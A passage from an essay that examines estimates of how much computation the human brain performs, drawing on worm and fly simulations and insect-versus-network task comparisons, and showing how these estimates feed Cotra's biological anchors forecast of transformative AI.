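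Later authors have not always kept this distinction. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites Carlsmith for the statement that the brain "does the equivalent of" 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then raises the figure by one or two orders of magnitude because the brain is highly efficient. But Carlsmith's number already describes what a computer would need with good software, so the increase makes more sense as an allowance for worse software. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls 10¹⁵ the amount needed for "brain-like competence in a brain-like way". This is closer to Carlsmith, whose median for running one particular type of brain model is also 10¹⁵, but "needed" is still too strong because the competence alone might take less. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit, on the grounds that how much a brain computes "has no canonical answer".

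### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom asked a different question in their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They wanted to know how much computation it would take to copy a human brain, with the same internal causes, at each level of biological detail. These rows of their table appear in Carlsmith's report and in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*:

| What the model represents | FLOP/s |
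|---|---|
| average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| electrical activity in detail | 10²² |
| the chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Later works differ on where the table ends. Zanichelli and colleagues give its range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, while Carlsmith gives 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³. The 10⁴³ figure is for the single-molecule level, which Zanichelli and colleagues probably left out. The difference has little practical importance. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, participants put the necessary level between spiking neurons and metabolism, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. They had come to discuss brain emulation, so they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

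Even the bottom of that range is a thousand times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Most of the gap comes from how operations are counted, not from biology. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse about a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived, while Carlsmith counts at most one signal per synapse each second. He also suspects that their figure for a spiking neural network is too low by their own method. Multiplying 10¹⁵ components by 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second gives 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

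An early simulation described in the roadmap gives a rough check on the higher rows. In 2006 an IBM supercomputer simulated 22 million neurons, with six compartments each, and 11 billion synapses. Running at a nominal 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, it took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, or about 6 million FLOP per synapse per simulated second. At that rate, a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That figure falls between the rows for spiking neurons and detailed electrical activity, which is about right for neurons with a few compartments. However, it includes computing power that the machine wasted, which Carlsmith's estimates deliberately exclude.

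### The recipe in a fly

FlyWire's map has about 5 × 10⁷ synapses between identified neurons. Nobody has measured the average firing rate across a fly's whole brain, so r has to be a guess. Four signals per second is a generous one, since it is four times Carlsmith's upper figure for people. With 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the recipe gives

5 × 10⁷ × 4 × 1 = 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s

5 × 10⁷ × 4 × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

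Counting all 130 million synapses the software detected would multiply both figures by about 2.4, much less than the hundredfold uncertainty in f.

The feeding model of Shiu and colleagues needs about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, well within this range. The match is partly a coincidence, because nearly all of that computation goes to updating the model's neurons, while the estimate above includes only synapses. A fly has about 400 mapped synapses per neuron, compared with thousands in a person, so neurons account for a larger share of the fly's total. At Carlsmith's 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, the fly's 139,255 neurons would add between 1.4 × 10⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. At the upper end, the neurons would require seven times as much computation as the synapses.

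A modern chip can easily supply any of these amounts. The roadmap judged in 2008 that modest computer clusters could already simulate a fruit fly's brain with multicompartment neurons. If the recipe is right, researchers have had enough computing power to simulate a whole fly for at least 18 years.

Confirming the recipe would require a model that does most of what a fly does using an amount of compute in this range. The success of point-neuron models of feeding and grooming suggests that f can be low for simple reflexes, but it can't show whether 2 × 10⁸ or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s would be enough for the whole animal. Many neurons in the fly's visual system also use graded signals instead of spikes, and the recipe has no proper way to count those.

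### Why the recipe falters on the worm

Most of the worm's neurons apparently do not spike, so this problem affects almost its entire nervous system. Because these neurons have no firing rate, r can only be the number of times per second that the modeller chooses to update each synapse.

A general formula for the cost of simulating a network, adapted from one in the roadmap, makes the difference clear:

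cost per second = u × N / Δt + f × N × p × r

N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron, u the FLOP for updating one neuron, and Δt the length of a time step. The first term covers the neurons and the second covers the signals between them. In a spiking network, a shorter time step increases only the first term. In a network of graded neurons, 1/Δt replaces r, so halving the time step doubles the whole estimate.

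The choice of step has a dramatic effect on the worm's total, especially when combined with the disagreement about how many synapses it has.

| Synapses | Updates per second | FLOP per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 1 | 5 × 10⁵ |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 × 10⁶ |
| 20,589 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 20,589 | 10,000 | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The largest figure for the worm is about 40,000 times the smallest. It equals the top of the fly's range, although the fly has about 460 times as many neurons. This doesn't show that a worm computes as much as a fly, because modellers choose short time steps to keep their equations accurate. A program may update a synapse 10,000 times a second even though the synapse's signal hardly changes over a tenth of a second.

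A better value for r would be the number of meaningfully different signals a graded synapse can send per second. Measuring it would require recordings much faster than the two frames per second used for the 2023 atlas of the worm's responses. Without them, the recipe can show that the worm's computation is well within a modern chip's capacity, but it can't usefully estimate the amount.

This is less of a problem for the human brain, where most neurons spike. A graded voltage fades as it travels along a nerve fibre, so it cannot easily carry a signal far. But some human neurons release transmitter continuously, including the light-detecting cells of the eye, and small changes in voltage can alter what a spiking neuron transmits. Carlsmith puts these effects among the "other" signals that add little to the total, but says he doesn't feel well informed about them. If a model had to update every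 human synapse each millisecond, the total would start at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with f still at one. Larson, in Open Philanthropy's notes, takes the worm as evidence that a nervous system can process information without spikes.

### Who has to prove what

Larson and Carlsmith also disagree about what to assume when evidence is lacking. Larson thinks anyone who says a model can leave something out has to show that it can. Until they do, he thinks an estimate should assume the worst case, including all the information processing inside cells. He notes that gene expression can be seen as a kind of computation, and that temperature and acidity affect how neurons work. He has tried and failed to show that a model can safely ignore such things. He concludes that there isn't enough evidence to justify any number for the human brain.

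Adam Marblestone, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts one FLOP per signal as a low estimate and asks which known processes would add to it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*. A complicated process can add little if it only needs an occasional update. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOP per signal. He would find thousands very strange, because a synapse has room for only a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy.

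The best case for starting with simple models is a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the muscles of a crab's stomach. Models with one compartment per neuron reproduce its rhythms well. Gene activity in the same neuron varies a lot from crab to crab, yet the circuit still works, so it seems that much of the molecular machinery serves to keep the rhythm stable. In a study that Carlsmith cites, researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce similar rhythms. Other good cases are the fly's feeding circuit and the retina, where fairly simple models predict many of the responses to light.

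The crab evidence also partly supports Larson's side, however. Eve Marder, who has long studied this circuit, told Carlsmith that its molecular mechanisms also let it change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most models can't do. A model that seems adequate for one behavior may therefore fail when the animal switches to another. Larson makes a similar complaint about worm models that crawl forward but can't reverse.

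The most striking evidence that single neurons are complex comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron to the millisecond. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. If every neuron required as much computation as the seven-layer network, a human brain would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, twice the level that Carlsmith considers unlikely to be necessary.

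But the larger network may not be the smallest that would work, and predicting a system's behavior can take much more computation than the system itself usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a supercomputer that forecasts a hurricane, where we wouldn't expect the hurricane to be able to perform the computer's other tasks.

The same mistake is easy to make with a computer chip. The graphics processor in Carlsmith's report has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Estimates of the brain's computation may be too high for a similar reason, because the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten underlying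 patterns.

Larson's rule makes sense for OpenWorm, which planned to remove details only after its model worked. It is much less suitable for estimating how much computation a brain needs, because there is no obvious level of detail at which the worst case should stop. A worst case that includes single molecules gives 10⁴³ FLOP/s, about 21 orders of magnitude more than the number of bits the brain has the energy to erase per second. Carlsmith distinguishes how neuroscientists should do their research from how someone should bet now on what they will eventually find. For a bet, it is better to start from simple models and widen the range of estimates to allow for what the models might miss.

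Simple models have a weakness as evidence, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. Larson suspects that simple models may be unable to explain the neurons they have so far failed to explain. Marblestone replies that the successes are mostly in circuits such as the retina because experimenters can reach these circuits easily and know their inputs and outputs. The fly's feeding circuit fits his explanation, since its inputs and outputs are also known. But this doesn't refute Larson, because nobody has tested the fly model nearly as well on circuits deeper in the brain.

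### Does the unsimulated worm raise the estimate?

The failure to simulate a worm's 302 neurons is only weak evidence that each neuron does more than the models assume. Even if each neuron does more, that is only weak evidence that a human brain needs much more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

A lack of computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for the worm modellers, as Carlsmith also concluded. Even if each of the worm's 302 neurons needed its own copy of the seven-layer network, running them all would take only 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 6% of the capacity of the graphics processor in his report.

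Worm models may fail because worm neurons perform a great deal of computation that nobody understands. They would also fail if the neurons were simple but the models had the wrong synaptic strengths, and modellers have not measured those strengths. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone says finding the right parameters is so hard that he doesn't think the failure is good evidence for any special computation inside worm neurons. He also sees no reason for the worm to need much computing power when it mostly has to swim around and follow food.

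The failure should change anyone's mind very little. Suppose, for illustration, that without the missing measurements a worm model would fail 95% of the time if simple neurons were adequate and 99% of the time if they weren't. After seeing it fail, someone who had thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that complicated neurons are needed from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%.

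Better data alone might not settle the matter. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and change every part of it, but their methods did not reveal how it organised its processing. According to the roadmap, an emulation needs only the parts, their connections and the rules by which they change, not this kind of understanding. If that is correct, the microprocessor result is less worrying, because a simulation of the chip's transistors runs the right programs without it. But worm modellers still lack many of those rules.

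Copying an animal's nervous system is also a different goal from matching the animal's abilities, and Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to match the human brain's abilities. His estimate could be correct even if a faithful copy of the brain needed a million times more computation. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Larson thought the worm's 302 neurons might not do a very large amount of computation relevant to its behaviour.

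This defence, however, weakens the case for the estimate. Carlsmith gets his main range by assuming that a brain model at a certain level of detail would perform the brain's tasks, and no one has confirmed this for any complete nervous system, even the worm's. If simple neuron models are inadequate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might still be enough for a machine that worked differently, but counting synapses would no longer be a reason to think so. The failure to simulate the worm is therefore more a reason to trust the estimate less than a reason to raise it. Carlsmith similarly lists the lack of a full worm model among his reasons for pessimism about how robust such numbers are.

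The last step, extrapolating from worm neurons to human ones, could produce an estimate that is too high or too low. The worm has only a few cells of each type, so each may have to perform several functions that a larger brain could divide among many, which would make worm neurons unusually complicated. But human cortical neurons have far more inputs and longer branches, and those branches contain the NMDA receptors that made Beniaguev's neuron so hard to predict. A finding about worm neurons would be useful evidence about human ones, but simply multiplying it by 10¹¹, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, would not give a reliable estimate of the brain's computation.

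### What evidence would change the estimate

The most useful worm experiment would first measure the missing parameters by recording how every neuron responds to its inputs, as Haspel and colleagues propose, and then use the results to build both a simple and a detailed model. If the simple model kept failing on new recordings and new behaviours while the detailed one succeeded, that would be evidence for a higher f. If both did equally well, Larson's worst case would become much harder to defend. The team would have to fit each model from the start, instead of removing parts from a finished one as BAAIWorm's team did. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly, because it is still unclear which biological details an emulation needs.

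Some experiments on mammals could change the human estimate more directly. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest teaching a single cortical neuron a task that their seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models greatly underestimate what neurons can compute. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Carlsmith's project, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Failure would be weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the experimenters might not have found a way to teach the neuron.

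Better measurements of basic quantities, such as firing rates, would also improve the estimates. If human neurons fired ten times a second on average, Carlsmith's upper figure would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, although Lennie's energy calculation makes that unlikely. Evidence that synapses need updating between spikes, or that the brain as a whole depends on very precise timing, could raise the total by a factor of a thousand or more. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second, but this may be a rare specialisation for locating sounds.

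The estimate would fall if models of whole groups of neurons could replace models of individual cells. Carlsmith considers this the most promising subject for further research, and on balance he finds the reasons to expect a lower number more persuasive than the reasons to expect a higher one. The fly would be a good test case. Researchers could replace groups of similar neurons in a working model with a few averaged quantities, refit the model, and see which behaviours it still reproduces. They would first need a model that reproduces enough of the fly's behaviour to show what the averaging loses.

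## Comparing artificial networks with insects task by task

Small animals can also inform a forecast without anyone having to simulate one. The forecaster finds a task that both an insect and an artificial network can do, estimates how much computation each uses, and divides the network's figure by the insect's. If this ratio is R, and the same ratio holds for people, a machine with human abilities would need

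C_machine = R × C_brain

Multiplying Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain by R gives 10¹⁶ FLOP/s if R is 10 and 10¹² if R is 0.001. The method still relies on an uncertain estimate of the insect's computation, based on its synapses and neurons, but it adds some evidence about how efficiently artificial networks turn computation into behaviour.

### A StarCraft player and a honeybee

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had to choose a value for R in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI (AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution). One of her comparisons was between a honeybee and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019).

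Rohin Shah summarised Cotra's reasoning in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*. Running AlphaStar took about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. The language model GPT-3 used somewhat more computation and seemed more sophisticated than a bee. This evidence suggests that R is around 1.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) responded to the comparison between AlphaStar and a bee by asking "Impressive at what?", with multiplayer games and stinging people as possible answers. He was right that the comparison can't produce a precise ratio, since neither can do the other's tasks, such as playing StarCraft or finding a flower. It is still weak evidence against very large values of R. If a network with a bee's worth of computation could play only noughts and crosses, that would have suggested that artificial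 networks waste nearly all their computation.

Cotra also compared human designs with evolved ones. In an interview with Filan (2021), she said eyes have more resolution than cameras and take less energy to make, while solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. She judged human designs to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse overall. She then took off one order of magnitude because a transformative machine wouldn't need to do everything a brain does, which left an R of 10. These adjustments are subjective, so she widened the range of her estimate a good deal.

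### Bees in a maze

*How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, a 2021 post by Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, compares how well bees and image classifiers learn a new category from very few examples. Shor wanted a task on which performance could be scored. She chose this one partly because a machine that learns new tasks quickly might have a large impact on the world, but mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and networks on it.

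The bee data came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. It then flew into a second chamber and chose among four pictures, one of which led to sugar water. During about three days of training, with some 80 rewarded visits per bee, the correct picture was identical to the sample. In the hardest test, the pictures were new and the correct one matched the sample only in category. The bees chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

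The bees did no better when the pictures were identical, so poor eyesight may have limited their performance. Shor estimated that the bees saw each picture at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

For the network, Shor used a 2019 system by Lee and colleagues that classified images of 32 by 32 pixels. Given one example from each of five categories, it was right 72.8% of the time. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five choices, which are harder than four. Other networks reached about 90%, but Shor picked the least accurate one listed because its accuracy was closest to the bees'.

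A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Shor took middle values from Carlsmith's ranges for human neurons, which gives

synapses: 10⁹ × 0.3 × 10 = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

neurons: 10⁶ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

The mushroom bodies, which handle much of the bee's learning and vision, make up about a third of its brain, so Shor counted a third of the brain's estimated compute, or 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. At five seconds per choice, the bee uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The network uses about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, a thousandth as much, so R is 0.001.

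### How firm is the factor of a thousand?

The five seconds is a guess because nobody timed the bees' choices, and a whole visit to the maze could have lasted up to about 30 seconds. The values for the bee's neurons matter even more. With the lowest figures in Carlsmith's ranges, the bee uses about 17 times as much computation as the network, and with the highest it uses about 90,000 times as much.

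The figure for the network is also rough. Shor scaled it from a different network by depth and image size, ignoring the width of the layers and how early each network shrinks the image. The figure could easily be several times too low.

Dividing Carlsmith's range for the human brain by a thousand gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a transformative machine. When Shor used this range in Cotra's model, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised moving it only to 2045, because the study's conclusions were very uncertain, and warned that the comparison favoured the network in several ways.

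Shor nevertheless thought the result broadly supported forecasts based on the brain, since a factor of a thousand isn't enormous compared with the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate. This is rather generous, because if a thousandfold difference in either direction would have counted as support, the method had little chance of failing. But the study makes it hard to believe that artificial networks need a million times more computation than an insect for this kind of task.

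Shah thought the ratio was too favourable to machines. A bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the network computes only what it needs for classification. The bees may also have known the right answer more than 60% of the time but sometimes flown elsewhere. In a reply to the post, Shah guessed that these problems changed the answer by a factor of about 50, so that a transformative machine would need 20 times less computation than a brain rather than 1,000 times less.

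Both comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because they used specialised systems. A single general-purpose model can now classify pictures, write programs and answer questions about either. Suppose such a model has 10¹¹ parameters, performs 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a small piece of text or image), and processes 300 tokens to classify a picture. It would use

2 × 10¹¹ × 300 = 6 × 10¹³ FLOP

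This is 3,000 times the figure for Shor's bee, so R has gone from 0.001 to 3,000 on the same task. The general model can do far more than a bee, and a bee can do far more than the 2019 classifier, so comparing them on a single task makes the one with broader abilities look inefficient.

### Networks that make a fly walk and fly

Walking is a better basis for comparison in one respect, because flies evolved to do it. Vaxenburg and colleagues, from Janelia and Google DeepMind, published the virtual fly body that the digital sphinx later used. They also published artificial networks that control the body without any fly wiring. HHMI Janelia shows the virtual fly following commands to walk at 2 centimetres a second while turning left and right, and reproducing a turn that a real fly made in flight.

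The sizes of these networks appear in a later study that used them as teachers, by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. A network of this kind performs about two FLOP per weight, one to multiply and one to add. The walking network takes 741 inputs, passes them through four layers of 512 units and produces 59 outputs, each with an average and a spread. Its weights number

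741 × 512 + 3 × 512 × 512 + 512 × 118 ≈ 1.2 million

so each decision takes about 2.5 million FLOP. To get FLOP/s, assume 500 decisions a second for walking and 5,000 for flight, because a fly beats its wings about 200 times a second.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Outputs | FLOP per decision | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 741 | 4 of 512 units | 59 | 2.5 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
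| Flight | 104 | 3 of 256 units | 12 | 3.3 × 10⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁹ |

Both totals fall within the range of 2 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s estimated earlier for the synapses in a fly's brain. This agreement means little because the estimate leaves out the nerve cord, which controls much of the legs' movement. The male fly's map has about 27,000 more neurons than FlyWire's map of a female brain. If the nerve cord has roughly that many neurons, each with as many synapses as a neuron in the brain, the same method gives an estimate of 4 × 10⁷ to 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for the cord. R for walking would then be between 0.3 and 30.

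The networks' tasks are also easier than the fly's. Of the walking network's 741 inputs, 455 describe the path and orientation the body should follow, so the network doesn't choose where to go. In flight, a separate program supplies the basic wingbeat, and the network only corrects it. Neither network looks for food, avoids predators or learns from experience.

### The same walk with fly wiring

Jin and colleagues trained a network wired according to the FlyWire map to imitate the original controllers, then improved it by trial and error. The connections were fixed, but training could adjust each neuron's properties and the links to the body. The team also tested a shuffled version of the wiring in which every neuron kept its number of connections, a control that reviewers of the sphinx study had wanted to see.

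The shuffled network could walk too, though less accurately. In the sharpest turn the team measured, its average error in body angle was 13.6 degrees, compared with 8.3 for the network with fly wiring. Part of this gap came from connection strengths, which only the fly network had. Without them, the fly network's error was 11.0 degrees. An ordinary layered network trained the same way had an error of 13.9 degrees.

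The fly's wiring helped, but there is reason to doubt that it worked as it does in a fly, because the team treated glutamate as excitatory. The same choice stopped the model of Shiu and colleagues from reproducing the inhibition of feeding. A network can evidently benefit from a fly's pattern of connections even when many of the connections probably have the wrong sign.

The fly-wired network is also much more expensive to run. Each of its roughly 139,000 neurons carries 32 numbers, and the program updates them in four rounds. If each update uses only a single table of 32 by 32 weights, a decision takes at least

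139,000 × 2 × 32 × 32 × 4 ≈ 10⁹ FLOP

This is over 400 times as much as the original walking network. A different design can therefore change R by a factor of more than 100, even when the body and the task stay the same.

### Small networks and easy tasks

Some controllers have been far smaller. ALVINN, a network that steered a test van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, took in a camera image of about a thousand pixels and had around 30 hidden units. Each steering decision needed less than 10⁵ FLOP. At ten decisions a second, that is under 10⁶ FLOP/s, less than a billionth of Carlsmith's figure for the human brain.

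Scaling up from that ratio in 1990 would have suggested that human-level AI needed about a million FLOP/s. But ALVINN could only follow a road. It couldn't plan a route or negotiate a busy junction, and a driver's brain does much more than keep the van in its lane.

Arithmetic gives an even less plausible answer. Shor points out that a computer can add two numbers with one FLOP, while a person takes a couple of seconds and so uses a couple of quadrillion FLOP. Scaling by that ratio would imply that a machine with human abilities needs less than one FLOP per second.

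| Task | Animal | Machine | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | person, 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1 FLOP | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Following a road | person, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | under 10⁶ FLOP/s | under 10⁻⁹ |
| Classifying a picture, specialised network | bee, 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10⁷ FLOP | 0.001 |
| Walking | fly's nerve cord, 4 × 10⁷ to 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s | 0.3 to 30 |
| Classifying a picture, general model | bee, 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 6 × 10¹³ FLOP | 3,000 |

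The obvious remedy is to choose tasks the animal evolved to do, but then it may have an advantage that the machine lacks. Shor hoped that sorting photographs was a reasonable compromise, natural enough for bees to do efficiently but unfamiliar enough that they hadn't evolved to know the answers. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows how much bees innately know about flowers and landscapes.

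Insects may have a clearer advantage in how few examples they need to learn. A Fortune article (2022) about Opteran, a company that models robot controllers on the bee's brain, reported that bees need orders of magnitude fewer training examples than a typical deep network. *Putting a bug in ML* (2018) describes a model of the moth's smell network that learned to read handwritten digits from one to ten examples of each. With so few examples, the model beat standard methods, including ordinary neural networks. These results don't give a value for R, because a system can learn from few examples and still use a lot of computation on each one.

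### Who pays for the training?

All the ratios in the table leave out the computation used to create the system. A commenter on Shor's post objected that most of the computation in machine learning goes into training. Shah's summary puts AlphaStar's final training run at about 10²³ FLOP. A worker bee that lives for six weeks, with a brain running at Shor's 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in its life, so AlphaStar's training took about two million times as much.

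This comparison is unfair to AlphaStar, which began with random weights, whereas a bee starts life with a brain that evolved to see, fly and learn. Shor suggests that a bee's learning during its life is more like GPT-3 picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt, after training has finished. On that view, AlphaStar's training should be compared with the evolution of bees and their ancestors, which took far more than 10²³ FLOP if one counts the computation in every brain along the way.

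Neither counting evolution as part of the bee's training nor leaving it out is clearly right. Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search, since they can design learning methods and borrow ideas from biology, but they also can't directly copy what evolution built into the bee. Either way, a forecaster who needs a date has to estimate the training compute from something other than a task comparison.

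### Matching abilities instead of copying animals

A forecast of AI needs networks that match an animal's abilities, but they don't have to copy its nervous system. This answers a neuroscientist who might object that none of these networks works like an insect, so the compute they require is irrelevant to brains. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model might have a completely different architecture from a person's brain, surpass people at some things and have gaps elsewhere.

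The fly controllers are good evidence for this reply. They produce a fly's walk with none of its wiring and no more than about 30 times the computation estimated for its nerve cord. People could build a machine that does this one task even though the fly's own circuits are hard to simulate. Similarly, the failure to emulate a worm isn't a reason to think capable machines are far away.

But the reply only works if the network matches the abilities the forecast depends on. A machine that could do a scientist's job would have to choose among many tasks, detect when a method was failing and learn things its designers had not anticipated. Sorting pictures in a maze tests a small part of that, and following a prescribed path tests even less. Adding up the compute used by many narrow networks would leave out whatever the animal uses to coordinate its abilities.

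One reply to Shor's post proposes a better experiment, which is to test how much of a bee's behaviour a drone could reproduce with a collection of existing networks. The drone would have to find flowers, remember where they were, avoid obstacles and get home, using one computer whose FLOP/s an engineer could measure. If it did these things in an unfamiliar meadow about as well as a bee, the resulting R would deserve much more weight than any in the table.

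## From a brain estimate to a date: the biological anchors forecast

Comparing machines with insects gives a rough idea of how much computation a capable system would use to run, but not how much it would take to train. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate both for transformative AI (TAI), and then when a company could afford the training. Her median estimate was about 2050. Many people adopted her forecast, and in a survey cited in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), it was one of the two most common reasons people gave for their own dates, after personal judgment.

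### From running a system to training it

Cotra starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain, drawing on Carlsmith's report. She multiplies this by ten, a factor she got by comparing human designs with evolved ones, so her system performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the system takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of easy reading.

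She then estimates the system's size, meaning the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, that training has to set. From the networks of 2020 she expected between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, and settled on about 30. That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the synapses in a human brain. The training compute is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

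F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The system has to learn from K × P^0.8 examples, where K is a constant that Cotra sets at 1,700 in a worked example. Because the exponent is below 1, a system with ten times as many parameters needs only about 6.3 times as many examples.

H is the effective horizon, or how long the system has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better. Trainers can score a model that predicts the next word almost immediately. A system learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone could judge it.

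Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and the networks of 2020 learned far less efficiently. AlphaStar practised StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, while professional players train for a few years. Evolution presumably selected animals for fast learning over many generations, so trainers might need horizons of months or years to produce fast learners. Shorter horizons might be enough, though, because people can give quick feedback on work that pays off slowly, and skills learned over short periods may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota system played 20-minute matches well with an effective horizon of only about two minutes.

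With a horizon of about nine hours, the central values give

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's own median for horizons around this length is 3 × 10³⁴. The two figures differ, probably because she combined wide ranges of values instead of multiplying their midpoints.

### Six anchors

Nobody knows which biological quantity is the right guide to training compute, so Cotra used six and gave each a weight. All the compute estimates assume 2020 algorithms.

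| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight | If the brain estimate were ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10 times more |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 63 times more |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10 times more |
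| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 63 times more |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 63 times more |
| Evolution | all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | no change |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. (The research group Epoch AI gives slightly different figures in its summary, including weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.)

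The lifetime anchor shows how much judgment goes into these totals. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because networks need far more data than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, had processed about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She then reduced the probability of totals below 10²⁷ FLOP, reasoning that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative system already. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

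Anchors with 80% of the weight depend on the brain-compute estimate. The evolution anchor depends instead on a worm:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode worm such as *C. elegans*. She put the worm's synapses at about 7,500, so her estimate of 10⁴ FLOP/s is little more than one operation per second for each synapse. This is low for an animal whose neurons mostly send graded signals. The range worked out earlier for the worm, 5 × 10⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, would raise the anchor to between 5 × 10⁴² and 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

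Other corrections are just as large. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates that also count the environment in which animals evolved. One, based on the energy the Earth receives from the sun, is 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and another, for simulating all the planet's molecules, is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Their own solar estimate assumes that nature processes information no more efficiently than a human body does, which gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

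Little of this affects the median forecast, because a median depends only on how much probability lies on either side of it. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, so the median falls among the medium-horizon estimates. The evolution anchor is already far above that point, so multiplying it by another two million doesn't change the median. Studying worms would change Cotra's date only if the findings also applied to human neurons.

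### From a training run to a year

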